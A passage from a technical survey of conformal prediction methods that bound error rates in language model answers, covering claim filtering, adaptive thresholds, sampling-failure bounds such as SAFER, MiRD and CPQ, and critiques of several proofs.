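Hoeffding's bound uses only the number of accepted answers and their average loss. The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the variance of the losses, which helps when errors are rare. The third method, e-CRC, treats the calibration answers as a series of bets against the claim that the error rate is above α. It starts with a stake of 1, which grows with each right answer and shrinks with each wrong one. A threshold passes if the stake reaches 1/δ, which is 10 here.

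| Bound | Fewest error-free answers that can certify a 10% target | Configurations certified |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 150 | 51 (7.1%) |
| Empirical Bernstein | 71 | 72 (10.1%) |
| Betting (e-CRC) | 49 | 80 (11.2%) |

None of the certified configurations exceeded its target on the test questions. Most were easy cases, since the betting method certified 72 of the 88 configurations in which losses varied little, but only 8 of the other 628. Kotte could certify data extraction into a fixed format, where the error rate was about 3%, with no answers withheld. No configuration was certified for Natural Questions, even at a 20% target.

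Kotte attributes the low counts to error rates far above the targets, but that is only part of the explanation. A system that gets 44% of questions wrong could still pass by declining most of them, but it would need a score that separates right answers from wrong ones and enough accepted answers to test.

The search procedure probably also kept some configurations from being certified. Kotte started from the strictest threshold that accepted at least 20 answers and stopped at the first threshold that failed. If the starting threshold accepted fewer than 49 answers, none of the three bounds could certify a 10% target even if every answer was right, so the search ended there. Starting from a looser threshold might have certified more systems.

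Looser targets helped only a little. Even at a target of 40%, the best bound certified 13% of the question-answering combinations. At that target, Hoeffding's bound did better than empirical Bernstein, certifying 57 combinations across all tasks compared with 48, because the Bernstein formula includes an extra term that outweighs its advantage when errors are common.

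## Removing doubtful claims from long answers, 2023–2026

A system that can only answer or abstain must withhold a whole page if one sentence is doubtful. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) proposed deleting only the doubtful claims. The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every remaining claim is correct.

### Choosing which claims to delete

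A language model first splits the answer into claims, short statements that someone could check separately. The program scores each claim, deletes those that score too low, and has the model rewrite the rest as prose. In the version that worked best, a claim's score depends on how many of five new answers to the same question support it.

Take an invented answer about the discovery of fluorine, in which the score is the share of ten fresh answers that support each claim.

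| Claim | Score | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Henri Moissan first isolated fluorine | 0.9 | yes |
| He did so in 1886 | 0.8 | yes |
| He used an electric current | 0.7 | yes |
| He built his apparatus from gold | 0.5 | no, from platinum |
| He won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1906 | 0.4 | yes |

Any threshold that removes the false claim also removes the true one about the Nobel Prize, which scores lower.

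To calibrate the threshold, people label every claim in a set of answers as true or false, and the program records the highest score among the false claims in each answer. For the answer above, that would be 0.5. An answer without false claims gets a value below all possible scores. With 500 calibration answers and α = 10%, the threshold is the 451st of these values in ascending order, the same rank as in split conformal prediction. If the threshold is 0.6, the program keeps only the claims in a new answer that score above 0.6. In the fluorine answer, this leaves Moissan's name, the year and the electric current.

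The proof is also the same, because a filtered answer contains an error exactly when its highest-scoring false claim is above the threshold. A stricter target removes more text. At α = 5%, the program would use the 476th value, and if that were 0.85, only Moissan's name would remain.

Mohri and Hashimoto treat the shortened answer as a prediction set. For example, "Moissan isolated fluorine" represents all the more detailed statements that imply it, and deleting details makes this set larger. The program never has to list the set, which avoids the main obstacle to using conformal prediction on free text. But the proof assumes that the language model that does the final rewriting neither adds nor drops a claim.

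### How much text the filter deleted

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. They labelled the claims themselves, because they had found many errors in labels from crowd workers. These are approximate results with the score based on fresh answers:

| Task | Answers free of error before | After | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | 25% | 80% | half |
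| Questions typed into Google | 78% | 93% | a quarter |
| Competition mathematics | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

Across 1,000 random splits, with half the answers used for calibration, the average share of correct answers closely matched the target. With only 25 calibration answers, the share varied between splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

They also tried a weaker guarantee, that at least a chosen fraction of the remaining claims are correct. For biographies they set the fraction at 70%. The filter deleted less text, but they describe the gain as small.

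Quach and colleagues had already included a similar method, called component selection, in Conformal Language Modeling (2023). It selects sentences from the sampled answers, such as single findings in drafts of a chest X-ray report, and guarantees that all the selected sentences are correct for at least a fraction 1 − α of questions. This guarantee holds with high probability and requires independent questions, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto's is marginal and requires only exchangeability.

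### Empty answers count as correct

An answer with no claims contains no false claims, so it satisfies the guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof depends on this, because the filter must always have a safe option when no claim scores well enough. In one of their examples, the filter deleted GPT-4's entire biography of the Colombian high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera, and the system returned a sentence recommending a search engine.

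A program could meet a 90% target without any scores by deleting all the text from nine in ten answers, chosen at random, and leaving the others unchanged, because an empty answer counts as correct. The share of correct answers therefore means little without the amount of text kept. Like abstentions in selective answering, empty answers can hide a high error rate among the answers that still contain text.

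Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, propose reporting the share of answers that are not empty and, among those, the share that contain no errors. They also measure whether the text left after filtering contains enough correct information to answer the question. A filtered solution to a mathematics problem, for example, can contain only true steps and still lack the result.

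### Adapting the threshold and the promise to the question

A single threshold tends to be too lenient for obscure subjects and too strict for familiar ones. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, replace it with a formula:

threshold(x) = β₁φ₁(x) + β₂φ₂(x) + … + β_dφ_d(x)

Each φ is a feature of the question or the answer, and the program fits the weights β to the calibration data. In the simplest case, each feature is 1 if the question belongs to a certain group and 0 otherwise, so each weight is the threshold for its group. Questions about the history of chemistry might get a threshold of 0.75 and questions about capital cities 0.4.

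The program uses quantile regression, which chooses weights so that a share 1 − α of the calibration values fall below the formula's threshold. It includes the new question in the fit and tests different values for that question's unknown highest false score, so that it treats old and new questions symmetrically. After a small random adjustment, the probability that a filtered answer is free of errors is exactly 1 − α within each group. This is much stronger than a guarantee that holds only on average over all questions, although no useful guarantee can hold for every individual question.

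Cherian and colleagues made two further changes to keep more of each answer. They combined four existing confidence scores, choosing the weights that let the filter keep the most claims. They also let the guaranteed probability that an answer is free of errors vary between questions. They used a separate part of the data to predict which probability would let the filter keep at least 70% of the claims, then calibrated it to make it accurate. Among similar questions with a guaranteed probability of 70–80%, between 70% and 80% of answers are free of errors.

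On medical questions answered by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the combined score raised the share of claims kept at a 90% target from 24% to 39%. When the guaranteed probability could vary between answers, most answers kept at least 70% of their claims, but the probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85%. On a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, the filter deleted almost all of the model's answer at the 90% level and kept nearly all of it at 63%.

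The second reader gets more text but also a 37% risk that some of it is wrong, which is high for medical advice. The reader at least knows the risk. In this test, a language model labelled the claims by comparing them with reference answers, many of which a language model had also written.

For biographies, Cherian and colleagues had to allow up to three false claims per answer because the scores were worse at separating true claims from false ones. A single threshold gave different error rates for people with popular and obscure Wikipedia pages. The adapted thresholds evened out the rates by keeping more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones.

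*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) tested eight topics with 300 answers each. With a single threshold and an 80% target, the share of Mistral 7B's filtered answers that were free of errors ranged from 73% for landmarks to 86% for inventions. For Gemma 3 12B, it ranged from 65% for artworks to 88% for movies.

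Their remedy, which doesn't need topic labels, uses a small neural network to predict a suitable threshold from an embedding of the prompt, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program divides each claim's score by this prediction, then calibrates one threshold for the rescaled scores on separate data. This narrowed the range to 79–82% for Mistral and 78–81% for Gemma. However, the proof guarantees only the overall average, and results for single topics varied more between random splits than before.

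The adapted threshold improved balance but did not preserve more text. Both it and the single threshold deleted about 80–90% of claims in most topics, including more than 80% of the correct ones. Mistral's answers were left with an average of 3.7 claims. A stronger model would presumably lose less, since it makes fewer false claims and a better score could identify them.

### Claims that depend on one another

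Deleting claims one at a time can leave others without support. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) uses the proof that √2 is irrational as an example. The step "p² is even" follows from "p² = 2q²", so if "p² = 2q²" is deleted, the reader has no reason to accept the step.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) requires each claim kept in an answer to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. A language model draws a graph that shows which claims rest on which others. For each possible threshold of doubt, the program removes the claims that exceed it and every claim that depends on them. Calibration then finds a threshold at which the whole remaining argument is sound with probability at least 1 − α.

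The guarantee holds even if the graph is poor, provided that people judge the remaining arguments directly. Missing links in the graph can make the filter delete more than necessary. To save work, Rubin-Toles and colleagues calibrated on labels that assumed the graphs were right, then checked the results against direct human judgments. The results met the targets on GPT-4's solutions to competition mathematics problems. With a target of 90%, the filter kept close to 80% of claims, and with a target of 85%, it kept nearly 90%. Filtering claims separately fell short of the target under this stricter definition of correctness.

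They also gave the shortened solutions back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. GPT-4 originally made errors on 28% of the problems.

| Risk level used for filtering | Errors after completing a coherent solution | Errors after completing separately filtered claims |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 11% | 17% |
| 15% | 14% | 19% |

Requiring coherence did not make the filtered solutions more complete. At α = 10%, 64% of the error-free solutions contained a correct final answer, the same share as with separate filtering. The graphs also suit only some kinds of text. For biographies, they were nonsensical and contained circular dependencies, because a person's birthplace, for example, doesn't follow from their profession. GPT-4o, which drew the graphs, had trouble with long solutions.

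For step-by-step reasoning, a program can avoid graphs by keeping everything before the first suspicious step. In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) set the cutoff using conformal risk control, with a loss of 1 if the kept steps contain a labelled error. With 500 calibration solutions and α = 5%, at most 24 of those solutions must still contain a labelled error after shortening.

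In one example, a boy has 90 cards, loses 8 and buys 14, and the task is to find the chance of drawing a card of a certain type. The model correctly counted the 90 cards and the 32 of that type he had left, but then gave the new total as 104 because it hadn't subtracted the 8 lost cards. The filter kept the first two steps and cut the rest. A second model continued from there and found the right total, 96.

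At a 5% risk level, this method kept 97% of steps in arithmetic problems and 82% in school mathematics problems. Accepting or rejecting each solution as a whole kept 96% and 78% at the same risk level. When four models tried to finish the shortened solutions, they did better than with the best alternative input in five of eight comparisons, by up to 5.5 percentage points. In the other three, they did about one point worse.

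The gains came from cases where the cut fell at or before the first error. When the original solution was wrong and the shortened version still contained an error, the second model was about 20 points less accurate than when it saw the question alone. A method that ranks steps well by AUROC can still leave only a short certified opening, because one false alarm near the start removes everything after it.

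### Sampling whole answers instead of cutting them

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) leaves the text of each answer intact. The program samples 20 answers to a question, scores each claim in an answer from 0 to 1 and multiplies the scores. It then picks at random among the answers whose product reaches a threshold τ, with abstention as an extra option. Five claims scored at 0.95 have a product of 0.77, while 30 have a product of 0.21, so a long answer needs higher claim scores to reach τ.

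Abstention has a weight of 0.1, and the 20 samples share the remaining 0.9 equally. Suppose eight samples pass and two of those eight contain errors. The passing samples have a total weight of 0.9 × 8/20 = 0.36, so the program abstains with probability 0.1/0.46, or 22%, and returns an answer containing an error with probability 0.09/0.46, or 20%. It abstains 69% of the time if only one sample passes, and always if none does.

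Calibration averages these error probabilities over questions with labelled samples. As in selective answering, a stricter threshold can remove right answers and leave a confident mistake, so for each question the program uses the highest error probability at the current threshold or any stricter one. It then chooses the lowest τ at which the average, plus a small allowance for the new question, is at most α. The guarantee is marginal and applies to picking from a batch of 20 in this way. For other ways of sampling from the model, Emmenegger and colleagues prove it only in the limit as the batches grow.

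They compared the method with a version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, using Llama 3.3 70B. Both methods met their targets. On mathematics problems, the filter left many solutions incomplete once the target reached 60%. At high targets, sampling produced complete solutions more often than the filter did, even with abstentions counted as incomplete. The share of its returned solutions that were complete also rose with the target.

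Another language model rated biographies returned by sampling as more complete and helpful than filtered ones, but filtering scored higher when the average included abstentions, since a few true facts about a person can be useful by themselves. Biographies returned by sampling were also slightly more likely to contain an error than non-empty filtered ones. Filtering therefore seems better suited to lists of separate facts, and sampling to arguments that need all their steps, although no human readers took part in the comparison.

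### Tests with retrieved documents

Many systems search for documents and give them to the model along with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). This makes errors less common but doesn't guarantee a limit on their rate. Chen and colleagues tested claim filtering in such systems on biographies, mathematics problems and Google queries. They always supplied a reference text meant to be sufficient to answer the question, so the tests did not measure errors caused by poor search.

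The filter kept more true claims when the scoring model also had the reference text. A small model trained to judge whether one text supports another scored biography claims at least as well as much larger language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Even so, the filter kept few true claims at high targets.

Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee weakened when they set the threshold on GPT-4's claims and applied it to answers by Qwen3-4B. The share of error-free answers fell below the target, especially at high targets and on mathematics. Some scores kept the share closer to the target, but only by deleting far more true claims, and they did not do so consistently with other models.

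They then replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The share of error-free answers fell sharply, and it fell further when more claims were replaced. This is a harsh test, because another model wrote the false claims to resemble a language model's mistakes. Adding false claims to the calibration answers as well brought the share back up to the target, as long as the developer did not underestimate how common they would be. But the scores could not reliably separate the planted claims from true ones, so the threshold had to rise, and many more answers were left empty.

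## Allowing for questions the model cannot answer, 2025–2026

A filter can remove wrong answers and doubtful claims, but it cannot add a right answer that the model never wrote. ConU and TRON, two of the 2024 methods for building sets of sampled answers, calibrated only on questions for which sampling had produced a right answer, so their guarantees did not cover other questions. Methods from 2025 and 2026 include those questions.

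### Two ways to miss

A prediction set can lack an admissible answer because none of the samples was admissible, or because one was and the filter removed it. Let p be the probability of a sampling failure, and let q be the probability that the filter removes every right answer when the samples contain at least one. Then

miss rate = p + (1 − p) × q = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

This rate rises with both p and q. If p is at most α and q is at most β, the miss rate is therefore at most

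1 − (1 − α)(1 − β) = α + β − αβ

With both levels at 5%, the limit is 9.75% rather than 10%, because the filter can lose a right answer only on the 95% of questions that have one. For an overall limit of 10%, a user can set both levels to 5.13%.

TRON had the same limit, but Wang, Geng and colleagues calibrated it without failed questions, so it did not protect against p exceeding α.

### Choosing how many answers to sample

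Wang and colleagues released SAFER in October 2025 and published it at ICLR in 2026. SAFER keeps the failed questions when choosing the number of samples. The developer sets a cap, such as 20 samples per question. For every number up to the cap, SAFER counts the calibration questions with no admissible answer among that many samples. It turns each count into a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the true failure rate, then picks the smallest number of samples whose bound is at most α.

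This invented example uses 1,000 calibration questions, with α and δ both at 5%.

| Samples per question | Questions with no right sample | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 24.3% |
| 5 | 70 | 8.5% |
| 10 | 45 | 5.7% |
| 13 | 36 | 4.7% |
| 20 | 31 | 4.2% |

Ten samples fail on only 4.5% of the calibration questions, but the bound is still above 5%. The program allows at most 38 failures, so if 12 samples leave 39, it chooses 13 samples. With only 200 calibration questions, it would allow at most four failures, or 2%.

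Testing 20 numbers of samples on the same questions requires no correction for multiple testing, for the same reason as in fixed-sequence testing. Extra samples can only reduce failures, so if any unsafe number passes, the largest unsafe number also passes.

If α were 4%, no number in the table would qualify, and SAFER would reject the target. The developer would then have to accept a higher risk, raise the cap or use a better model. SAFER rejects the target as a whole, not individual hard questions. When every sample for a new question is wrong, the program cannot detect this and still returns a set. The question then counts as one of the misses that α allows.

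### Filtering the samples

Next, the program calibrates the filter on the 964 questions that have a correct answer among their 13 samples. Leaving out the other 36 does no harm here, because β applies only to questions with a correct sample and α covers the rest.

Wang and colleagues score an answer by adding up −ln of its token probabilities, so a less likely answer gets a higher score. In the fluorine example, "Henri Moissan" scores 0.56, "Humphry Davy" 1.61 and "Moissan" 2.30. A threshold of 1.8 would keep the first two. Conformal risk control picks the lowest threshold that removes every right answer from no more than a set number of calibration questions. With β at 5%, that number is 47 of the 964.

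### Tests of SAFER

Wang and colleagues tested SAFER on 2,000 TriviaQA questions, using half for calibration in each random split. They accepted an answer if its sentence similarity to the reference was at least 0.6. With α and β both at 5%, the limit on the miss rate is 9.75%. LLaMA-3.1-8B's miss rate averaged 8.44% across splits, with a standard deviation of 1.37 percentage points. The averages for the other four models ranged from 7.71% to 8.90%.

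Keeping the failed questions helped control the rate of sampling failures. With a 3% target, OpenChat-3.5 failed on more than 6% of test questions when TRON chose the number of samples, while SAFER stayed within the targets it accepted. The filter also shortened the answer sets, though not by much at strict levels. With β at 10%, it reduced LLaMA-3.1-8B's average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5.

The strictest α that Wang and colleagues report on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, is 25%. Qwen2.5-7B produced no right answer for 37% of these questions with one sample and for about 22.3% with 19, and further samples barely helped. With 1,000 calibration questions, the upper bound on a rate of 22.3% is about 24.6%, so SAFER would have to reject any target below that for this model. The prompt included the passage, so sampling failure can be common even when the model is given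 the source text.

### A gap in SAFER's proof

Wang and colleagues state their final guarantee as a true miss rate of at most α + β − αβ for at least 95% of calibration sets. The proof in their appendix does not establish this. It shows that sampling failures stay below α for at least 95% of calibration sets, but that the filter's chance of losing every right answer is at most β only on average over calibration sets. It then combines the two limits as if the β limit held for each calibration set.

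The claim can be false. Suppose that sampling fails on 3% of questions however many samples the program draws, and that α is 5% and β is 40%, one of the settings in the TriviaQA test. The claimed limit is then 43%. The true miss rate exceeds this limit if the filter loses the right answer on more than 41.2% of the remaining questions. With 1,000 calibration questions and no tied scores, the filter loses 40% on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Allowing for refusals, the true miss rate exceeds the limit for about one calibration set in five, rather than one in 20.

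At stricter levels, the sampling stage's safety margin hides much of the problem. When both levels are 5%, the Clopper–Pearson bound usually keeps sampling failures to about 4%, which leaves the filter some room to exceed its own level.

The spread in the test results suggests that the margin is not quite enough. The limit of 9.75% is less than one standard deviation above LLaMA-3.1-8B's average of 8.44%. If the results follow a bell curve, about 17% of splits were over the limit. But that figure overstates the problem, because each split measured the miss rate on only 1,000 test questions. Test noise alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.88 points. Subtracting it leaves

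√(1.37² − 0.88²) ≈ 1.05 points

for the variation in the true rate, which would put about 11% of calibration sets over the limit. For OpenChat-3.5 with β at 40%, where the average was 42.25% and the limit 43%, the same calculation gives about 30%. These are rough estimates, since all the splits reuse the same 2,000 questions, but both are well above 5%.

The spread was much larger in a test of GPT-4o mini on CoQA that used agreement between samples as the score. At a limit of 47.5%, the average miss rate was 39%, with a standard deviation of 11 points. Test noise cannot explain that much variation. Many answers have the same agreement score, so a small change in the calibration set can probably switch the filter from removing nothing to removing a great deal.

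A developer could repair the guarantee by also using a Clopper–Pearson bound for the filter, with separate calibration questions and half of δ for each stage. With 964 questions for the filter and β at 5%, the filter could then lose the right answer on at most 34 of them, instead of 47. Separate questions are needed because SAFER uses the same data to choose the number of samples and to calibrate the filter, which its proof also fails to account for. Conformal Language Modeling (2023) avoids both problems by directly testing how often the final sets miss the right answer.

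Without the stricter filter, separate calibration questions would still support a marginal guarantee. Its limit would be α + β − αβ, plus at most δ to account for calibration sets where the rate of sampling failures exceeds α.

### The lowest risk that sampling allows

The sampling stage does not always need its own risk level. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, fix the number of samples and set one target for all misses. A calibration question with no right sample counts as a miss at every threshold. Conformal risk control then finds the strictest filter that keeps total misses within the target.

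This lets the filter use any allowance left over from sampling. With 1,000 calibration questions and a 9.75% target, the rule allows 96 misses of any kind. If 36 are sampling failures, the filter can lose the right answer on 60 others, compared with 47 under SAFER. But the guarantee is marginal, so some of this gain comes from a smaller safety margin.

No filter can bring the miss rate below the rate of sampling failure. Li and colleagues therefore define a minimum achievable risk for n calibration questions:

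minimum risk = failures / (n + 1)

*SConU* (2025) had defined a similar minimum. Wang, Kuang and colleagues give the same formula for their method, which is based on a model's activations. Like LofreeCP, their method keeps failed questions in the calibration set and gives them an infinitely bad score.

Li and colleagues say that their guarantee holds for any target at or above this minimum, but their own threshold rule requires slightly more. Conformal risk control counts the new question as a possible miss, so a threshold exists only if

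(failures + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 1,000 questions and 100 failures, no threshold meets a 10% target, even one that keeps every sample, because the rule requires 101/1,001, or 10.09%, to be at most 10%. The stated minimum is 9.99%, which wrongly implies that the target is achievable. The rule allows at most 99 failures at this target. The stated minimum is always too low by 1/(n + 1), which hardly matters with 1,000 questions but is a full percentage point with 99. The formula of Wang, Kuang and colleagues omits the same term.

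The minimum is also estimated from one calibration set, which may contain unusually few failures by chance. Suppose the true rate of sampling failure is 11% and the target is 10%. About one calibration set in seven would contain 99 failures or fewer and so pass the rule, but the true miss rate for each of these would be at least 11%. The marginal guarantee holds only if the system refuses the target for all the other calibration sets and those refusals count as having no misses. SAFER's bound accepts at most 84 failures here, and fewer than one calibration set in 100 would have so few.

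Li and colleagues tested their method on six datasets, including medical and financial questions, with five open-weight models and 20 samples per question. On average over 100 random splits, coverage usually fell short when the target was below the minimum, and was close to the target or better when the target was above the minimum. Drawing more samples lowered the minimum, but by less and less, and a stricter admission rule raised it.

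The minimum describes a whole collection of questions and doesn't identify which ones will fail. For a single question, a program would need to estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of the answers that have not yet appeared among the samples.

### An average bound on sampling failures

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, return to separate limits for sampling and filtering, but they avoid the confidence bound that SAFER uses for sampling. For a fixed number of samples and N calibration questions, they estimate the failure rate as

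(failures + 1) / (N + 1)

and prove that, on average over calibration sets, this figure is at least the true rate. As in conformal risk control, the added 1 counts the new question as a failure in advance.

They compared this figure with Clopper–Pearson and Hoeffding bounds for eight models on TriviaQA, averaging over 500 random splits. At every number of samples, their figure was above the average failure rate on the test questions and below both of the other bounds. The same was true for six models on CoQA and two on Natural Questions.

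The bound was often very close to the measured failure rate. When an entailment test decided which TriviaQA answers were right, LLaMA-3.1-8B failed on 17.79% of questions with five samples, and the average bound was 17.82%. With 20 samples, the failure rate was 10.73% and the average bound was 10.74%. The 70-billion-parameter version failed on 6.93% of questions with five samples and 4.50% with 20.

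MiRD's figure is lower than the other bounds because it promises less. Suppose 200 of 4,000 calibration questions fail and δ is 5%.

| Method | Figure for the failure rate | When the figure is too low |
|---|---|---|
| MiRD | 5.02% | for nearly half of calibration sets |
| Clopper–Pearson | 5.6% | for at most 5% of calibration sets |
| Hoeffding | 6.9% | for at most 5% of calibration sets |

The share of failures in a calibration set equals the true failure rate on average. MiRD adds only about 0.02 percentage points to this share, which varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 0.34 points. If the true rate is 5%, the MiRD figure will therefore be below 5% for about 47% of calibration sets.

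The limit on the overall miss rate has the same weakness. In its tighter version, it is

β + (1 − β) × (average of MiRD's figure over all calibration sets)

where β is the filter's risk level, as in SAFER. A developer has one calibration set and doesn't know that average. Putting the observed 5.02% into the formula gives a good estimate of the limit but not a guaranteed one. Li and colleagues' rule avoids this problem because the user fixes the target in advance and the data only choose the threshold.

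### Reference answers in place of sampled ones

MiRD also keeps failed questions when it calibrates the filter. These questions have no correct sample to score, so Hu and colleagues score the reference answer for every calibration question instead. For a new question, the relevant score is the best score among its correct samples.

The proof assumes that these two kinds of score are exchangeable whenever the new question has a correct sample. As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, this is stronger than assuming that the questions are exchangeable. The calibration scores come from all questions, including those the model cannot answer, while the new score comes only from questions with a correct sample.

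The assumption cannot be exactly true for the score used in their experiments if sampling ever fails. An answer's score is 1 minus the share of samples with the same meaning. With five samples, a right answer that appears at least once scores 0.8 or lower. When sampling fails on a question, the reference answer matches no sample and scores 1. Some calibration questions therefore have a score that is impossible for a new question with a right sample.

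One of the two defences Hu and colleagues offer is that a developer can compare the two scores on calibration questions where sampling succeeded. They concede that this comparison can make the assumption more plausible but cannot prove it.

Their other defence is much stronger and doesn't need the assumption. It starts with a filter calibrated only on questions that have a right sample. When a new question also has one, the probability that this filter removes every right answer is at most β. MiRD also calibrates on the failed questions, giving them the worst possible score. This can only loosen the threshold, which only adds answers to the set, so MiRD's filter meets the same limit.

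This argument works as long as the reference answer never scores better than the best correct sample. It could fail when the scores are token probabilities. If the reference is "Henri Moissan", with a probability of 57%, and the only correct sample is "Moissan", with 10%, the calibration score is better than the score of any correct answer the filter could keep. Enough questions like this would make the threshold too strict.

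The second defence also implies that MiRD's overall limit is looser than necessary. Giving failed questions the worst possible score has the same effect as counting them as misses at every threshold, as Li and colleagues do. Their guarantee then applies to MiRD's filter, so β alone limits the overall miss rate, provided β is comfortably above the sampling failure rate. With β at 10% and a failure rate of 5%, MiRD's formula gives a limit of about 14.5%, although the sets should miss no more than about 10% of the time. When the failure rate is too high for β, the threshold rises to 1 and the filter keeps every sample. This would happen to LLaMA-3.1-8B under the entailment test with β at 10% and five samples, since sampling fails on almost 18% of questions.

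In the TriviaQA tests with five samples, MiRD's filter stayed within β for all eight models. It lost right answers less often than ConU's filter but produced larger sets. Hu and colleagues argue that MiRD adds the extra answers where they are useful. They called a question hard if the model's top answer was wrong, and found that MiRD usually gave hard questions larger sets than easy ones, while ConU often gave hard questions smaller sets on CoQA. But they used the same β for both methods, and MiRD's threshold is looser at any given β. Separating the benefit of keeping failed questions from the effect of a looser threshold would require comparing the methods at equal coverage.

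## Estimating the answers never sampled, 2025–2026

The answers sampled for a question can help estimate whether the right one is missing. If ten samples give ten different names, the model could probably produce many more, and the right one may not have come up yet. If all ten agree, further sampling would probably produce few new answers.

The missing mass is the total probability of the answers not yet sampled, which is also the chance that the next sample will give a new answer.

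### The Good–Turing estimate

Nobody can add up the probabilities of answers that never appeared, but the answers that appeared exactly once provide an estimate. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953:

missing mass ≈ N₁ / t

where t is the number of samples and N₁ is the number of answers that occur once among them. Suppose ten samples for the fluorine question name Moissan five times, Davy twice, and Ampère, Scheele and Gay-Lussac once each. Three answers occur once, so the estimate is 3/10, or 0.3.

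This works because the ten samples were equally likely to come in any order. The last one gives a new answer exactly when that answer appears nowhere else in the batch, which is true of three of the ten. The tenth draw therefore had about a 30% chance of giving a new answer, and the eleventh should have a slightly smaller chance.

As with semantic entropy, the program first has to group the samples by meaning. If one of the five Moissan answers were worded differently and the program counted it separately, four answers would occur once and the estimate would rise to 0.4.

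Ten samples give only a rough figure. Kalai and colleagues restate a limit on the error that McAllester and Ortiz proved in 2003. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|missing mass − N₁/t| ≤ 1/t + 2.42 × √(ln(4/δ) / t)

For ten samples and δ = 5%, the right-hand side is 1.70, which is uninformative because neither quantity can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.10 would take about 2,600 samples. Kalai and colleagues use the formula for facts in training text, where t is very large.

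The error is usually smaller than this worst case, but it can still matter. If a model answers "Davy" 90% of the time and "Moissan" 10%, there is a 35% chance that all ten samples name Davy. The estimated missing mass is then zero, although the true value is 10%, all of it on the right answer, Moissan.

### A label for everything else

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) build the estimate into a method called CPQ. Its prediction sets can contain sampled answers and an "everything else" label, which stands for every answer the model has not yet given. If the right answer was not sampled, a set with this label still counts as covering it.

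CPQ scores a sampled answer as 1 minus its estimated probability, and the label as 2 minus the estimated missing mass. In the experiments, the program estimated probabilities by scaling down each answer's share so that the shares and the missing mass added up to one.

| Answer | Times sampled | Estimated probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henri Moissan | 5 | 35% | 0.65 |
| Humphry Davy | 2 | 14% | 0.86 |
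| André-Marie Ampère | 1 | 7% | 0.93 |
| Carl Wilhelm Scheele | 1 | 7% | 0.93 |
| Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac | 1 | 7% | 0.93 |
| Everything else | 0 | 30% | 1.70 |

The method then applies split conformal prediction. Each calibration question gets the score of its true answer if the model sampled that answer, and the score of the label otherwise. The true answer therefore always has a score, so the standard proof applies and guarantees marginal coverage at any target level, including 99%. Conformal Language Modeling and SCOPE-Gen can return only sampled answers, so they cannot guarantee coverage at every target level.

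With a 90% target and 1,000 calibration questions, the threshold is the 901st lowest score. If the samples included the right answer for 950 of the questions, the threshold is at most 1 and the program hardly ever uses the label. If they included it for only 850, the threshold is the 51st lowest score among the 150 failures. If the question with that score had an estimated missing mass of 0.4, the threshold is 1.6, and every new question with an estimate of 0.4 or more gets the label. The fluorine question's estimate is 0.3, so its set holds all five names without the label.

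A set with the label is always valid because it contains every answer, sampled or not. Such a set rules nothing out, so Noorani and colleagues design CPQ to use the label as rarely as possible. They also write that CPQ drops sampled answers from sets that contain the label. Their printed rule would not drop those answers, and a set without them could miss a right answer the model had already given.

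### When to stop sampling

CPQ also decides how many samples to draw for each question. Each extra sample lowers the missing mass by less, on average, than the one before. With a fixed total budget, the best plan is to keep sampling a question while the next draw is still worth enough. Noorani and colleagues derive an estimate of that gain from the answers that have occurred exactly twice:

expected fall in missing mass ≈ 2 × N₂ / t²

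In the fluorine example, only Davy occurs twice, so one more sample should lower the missing mass by about 2 × 1/100, or two percentage points. The program stops sampling when the estimated gain falls below a cutoff, which the developer sets on separate calibration data to keep the average number of samples within budget.

The rule needs some initial samples because no answer can have occurred twice after a single draw, so the estimated gain is zero even if many answers remain unsampled. Noorani and colleagues acknowledge that both estimates are noisy with very few samples. A bad estimate wastes samples or adds unnecessary labels, but it does not affect the coverage theorem, since the program processes calibration questions and new ones the same way.

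### How often CPQ needed the label

Noorani and colleagues tested CPQ on 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using answers from Mixtral 8x7B. For comparison, they added the same label to Conformal Language Modeling and SCOPE-Gen, and gave all three methods the same average number of samples. At a 95% target, CPQ used the label in 16% of sets, Conformal Language Modeling in 70% and SCOPE-Gen in 61%.

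Part of the first gap probably arises because Conformal Language Modeling is designed to give a stronger, high-probability guarantee. The figures also varied widely between random splits, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points for CPQ and 26 for SCOPE-Gen.

Two other tasks were harder for Llama 3 8B. One asks the model to work out a date from a short description, and the other asks it to name the shape that a line of drawing code produces. A set with the label always counts as covered, so all the misses are among the sets without it. The last column below shows the reported miss rate divided by the share of sets without the label.

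| Task | Coverage target | Sets with the label | Approximate miss rate among other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 90% | 0% | 11% |
| School mathematics | 95% | 16% | 6% |
| School mathematics | 97% | 48% | 8% |
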